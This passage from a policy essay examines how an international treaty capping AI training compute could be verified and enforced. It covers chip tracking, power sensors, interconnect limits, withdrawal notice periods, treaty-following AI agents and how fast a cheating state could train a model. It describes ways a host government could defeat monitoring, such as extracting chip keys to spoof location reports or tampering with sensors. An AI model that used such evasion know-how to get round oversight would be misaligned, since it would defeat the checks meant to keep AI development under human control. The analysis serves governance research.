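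But governments sometimes accept inspections from a rival so that they can inspect the rival in return. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia let each other's officers into their missile bases and carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. Peacekeeping offers contributors nothing comparable, since Malawi's soldiers in Congo did not make Tanzania, which also kept troops there, any safer at home. An AI agreement could therefore have a source of support that the Brigade lacked, provided each power feared the other's progress more than it valued its own freedom to train AI systems.

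That condition can disappear. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences that the treaty banned. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the successor to START, in 2023 and accused the United States of breaking it. New START has since expired. AI may strain such a bargain more than missiles did. Finke puts the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at about seven months, so a few months of undetected cheating could change which country is ahead.

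There is therefore a strong case that the agency would depend more on political support from the United States and China. Reciprocity could keep an agreement between them stable for years, but it would not sustain the agency if either government left.

### What control of the chips can replace

The body would be in a better position against other countries than most peacekeepers are. A mission in Congo needs Congo's cooperation, whereas a government that wants a frontier AI project needs chips it probably cannot make. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that export controls can keep computing power in a few countries, which reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

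MIRI's draft builds on this with a useful default, under which a factory that makes AI chips must stop making them whenever inspectors cannot monitor it. If inspections failed, the supply of chips would fall, just as a failed vote restored sanctions on Iran under the snapback rule. In practice, the government of the country where the factory stood would still have to enforce the stoppage.

Supply controls would work well against a country with few chips and no means of making more. They would do little in the short term against one that already had several large data centres, because it could keep using the chips it had. They would also do little against the United States, whose companies design many of the leading chips and whose government organises the existing export controls. China is building its own chip industry, partly because of those controls.

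Because chip production is concentrated, a small group of suppliers can do what would otherwise require the consent of many governments. Keeping that group together is easier than keeping the Security Council, a host country and a dozen troop contributors together, but losing one member would weaken it more.

### Which checks need the host's cooperation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips in use for months. They are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The table adds measures from the two MIRI reports and sorts everything by how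 much the inspected government has to do, to show what an agency might still see if that government withdrew its consent.

| Check or control | What the inspected government must keep doing | If it stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence and satellite images | Nothing | Continues |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Nothing, though supplier governments must help | Continues as far as delivery |
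| Whistleblowers | Protect them, or at least fail to catch them | Continues, at greater risk to the informants |
| Chips that need regular licences to run | Nothing, unless it can break the lock | The chips stop |
| Chips that report their location | Leave them connected and intact | The reports stop, or become false |
| Power sensors and data taps | Let inspectors install, service and read them | The readings stop |
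| Site visits, staff interviews and re-running of declared work | Open buildings, records and offices | Ends at once |

The location check measures how long the chip takes to reply to messages from servers in known places, which shows roughly how far away it is. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. If engineers extract the key, they can put it in another device that replies from the declared site while the real chip works elsewhere. Without inspectors in the building, a government with a good laboratory would have time to try this.

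Inspectors can use power sensors to check an operator's declaration of what its chips have been doing. They re-run a sample of the declared work on computers both sides trust, then compare the declared work with the total chip activity estimated from the sensor readings. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little remains for a secret training run. The method needs reliable sensors and a shared computing centre, and a hostile host could interfere with the sensors and withdraw from the centre.

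Some controls need less attention once they are in place. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the cables between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside it and very slow ones to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, because sending text requires little data, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run, which requires them to exchange huge amounts of data. The limit would keep working if a council stopped meeting, but a technician could undo it by installing new cables, so inspectors would have to check that nobody had rewired the building.

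A more ambitious design puts a secure processor next to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. But they warn that the vast majority of the methods they cover still need years of development. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the chip-based checks and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress on them.

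Technology cannot yet replace political agreement. Site visits and interviews could begin soon, but they depend most on the host country's cooperation. Chip locks could keep working after the host withdrew consent, but nobody has built them to the necessary standard. National intelligence is available now and needs no permission, but governments control it. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find its results harder to verify. A small country would have to take Washington's or Beijing's word for what they showed. If an agreement broke down tomorrow, most of the surviving checks would be ones national governments already had.

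Other governments could at least draw conclusions from a loss of access. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that governments could presume it hid a more serious one, as they do in nuclear inspections. The agency would then not have to prove what was happening at a site it couldn't enter, but governments would still have to decide how to respond.

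*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different kind of commitment, in which governments would deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that follow instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse an official's order to help with a forbidden project. The article presents this as a way to make promises that do not rely on continued good faith, if developers and lawyers can solve several open problems. However, a government could replace the agent with one that does not follow the treaty, and its rivals would need access to its computers to find out.

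### How an AI agreement might end

Finke studies when the restrictions should loosen, which most proposals leave vague. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computation used to train an AI system. They cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the cap when met but leave the agreement in force, from termination conditions, which end the agreement for good. Termination is the extreme case of relaxation, since a high enough cap restricts nobody. If a new safety method passed an agreed test, for example, the parties might raise the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP and keep the inspectors in place. With gradual steps like this available, a government that had lost patience could bargain for a higher cap instead of leaving. The Security Council did something similar when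 it gave the UN force in Somalia a milder mandate in 1994, although the troops had stopped attacking by then.

The eight treaties Finke surveys mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave, and none includes conditions that would show its work was finished. Finke judges possible conditions, in order of importance, by how accurately they track the danger, how much freedom they leave to governments, how easily others can verify them, and whether they have a good precedent. A fixed end date is simple to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies that expect the cap to lapse can prepare to train as soon as it does. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its view of how much risk to run.

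Finke therefore recommends two stages. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Finke bases this plan on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to do research before they agreed on binding limits. Unlike the convention, the plan would apply restrictions from the start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

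The plan has the same weakness as an expiring UN mandate. The agreement would end after five years unless the parties extended it, so a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposal and wait. The United States had that advantage over France in the negotiations on Lebanon. Finke's partial remedy is to let a chosen group of signatories approve the conditions without the rest. This would stop a single government from blocking the next stage, but that government could still withdraw.

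Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre. The signatories would want to be free of the cap before that country overtook them. Finke uses four months because builders have completed one frontier facility in about that time, although the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre is 12 months. Four months' notice would be fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

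Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice to protect signatories from each other, whereas a short notice period protects them from an outsider. They want the departing country to spend those months giving up or disabling its large chip clusters, under the supervision of the technical body and the council's members.

### Seven hours and twenty-nine days

Both notice periods are long compared with a training run. Suppose a government already has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, the cluster performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The duration of a run is its total FLOP divided by this rate.

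| Size of training run | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (above this, MIRI's draft bans training) | 69 hours | 7 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Belfield's figure for GPT-4) | 58 days | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days |

These times assume that the chips are already installed, powered and connected, that the data and software are ready, and that nothing breaks. They cover one final training run, but not the experiments before it or the work afterwards that makes a new model useful. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and the use of 50 per cent of capacity, which they call realistic but optimistic. Their assumptions would cut the times by more than half. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

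In four months the larger cluster could complete four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, one after another. A government that cheated would skip its notice period and start the first without telling the others, who would then depend on how quickly they could detect the run and respond. MIRI's draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to open a site once the council has agreed to an inspection. If its rivals used both steps, at least six days could pass before an inspector arrived, even if the council agreed instantly. By then the cluster could have finished a run the size of GPT-4's.

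Peacekeeping forces usually lost their effectiveness more slowly. The Brigade failed to act against the FDLR less than two years after it was created, but Goma did not fall for the second time until more than eleven years after the Brigade defeated M23. Mali's government obstructed UN flights for about 17 months before it told the mission to leave. Some collapses were much faster. In 1967, Egypt removed the UN force from its border posts within days. But diplomats often had months to find other troops or change a government's mind, and Congo did change its mind about MONUSCO's departure.

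An AI agency might not have that time. If it lost access to a country with a large working cluster for one month, it could miss the training run it was created to prevent. This weakens the argument from control of the chip supply, because that control takes effect over years, as old hardware falls behind. It also gives the parties more reason to agree on the response in advance, while they still trust one another.

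The comparison has limits, because a finished training run is not yet a disaster. Governments might still persuade the model's owner not to use it, or threaten the data centre. They could also gain time by reducing the number of chips. Scher and colleagues consider an agreement that would scrap existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to keep the chips so that people could keep using current AI systems, and they acknowledge the concern that a country could then break out quickly.

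### The danger of a body nobody can stop

If an agency could still act after governments withdrew their support, they could no longer correct it. Its staff would have a career interest in keeping it running. Finke warns that some actors might spend money to keep an agreement in force after safe development had become possible. Companies would have a motive to do this if the cap protected their older products from new competition.

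The rules could also become too loose or too strict over time. If better methods kept cutting the computation needed by two-thirds a year, the historical rate, for five years despite a ban on research, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would match one that needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start (3⁵ = 243). The agency would then be permitting the kind of system it was meant to prevent. If researchers instead found a reliable way to make powerful systems safe, the same limit would needlessly block useful work. MIRI's draft requires consensus for any lasting change, which guards against loosening the limit hastily but also lets one government block a tighter limit.

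Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse powers to centralise chips and keep track of researchers, but argue that an uncontrolled race would be worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good argument for an agreement if superintelligence is near, but it doesn't settle who would restrain the agency. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several governments. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to very large computing projects and protect confidential data. If a monitoring device could also shut chips down, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use for enforcement.

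Requiring several approvals makes coercion depend on political consent again. That requirement is reasonable for the power to switch off another country's computers but too strict for routine monitoring, because an unnecessary shutdown could close a hospital, while an unnecessary inspection may leak a trade secret or waste a week. A treaty could therefore let the chip register and inspections continue until a large majority voted to end them, and make the power to disable chips expire every few years unless a large majority renewed it. No member could veto either vote. A badly divided membership would then lose the power to shut down a data centre but keep the legal right to know what was inside. The inspectors' ability to exercise that right would still depend on the government that controlled the building.
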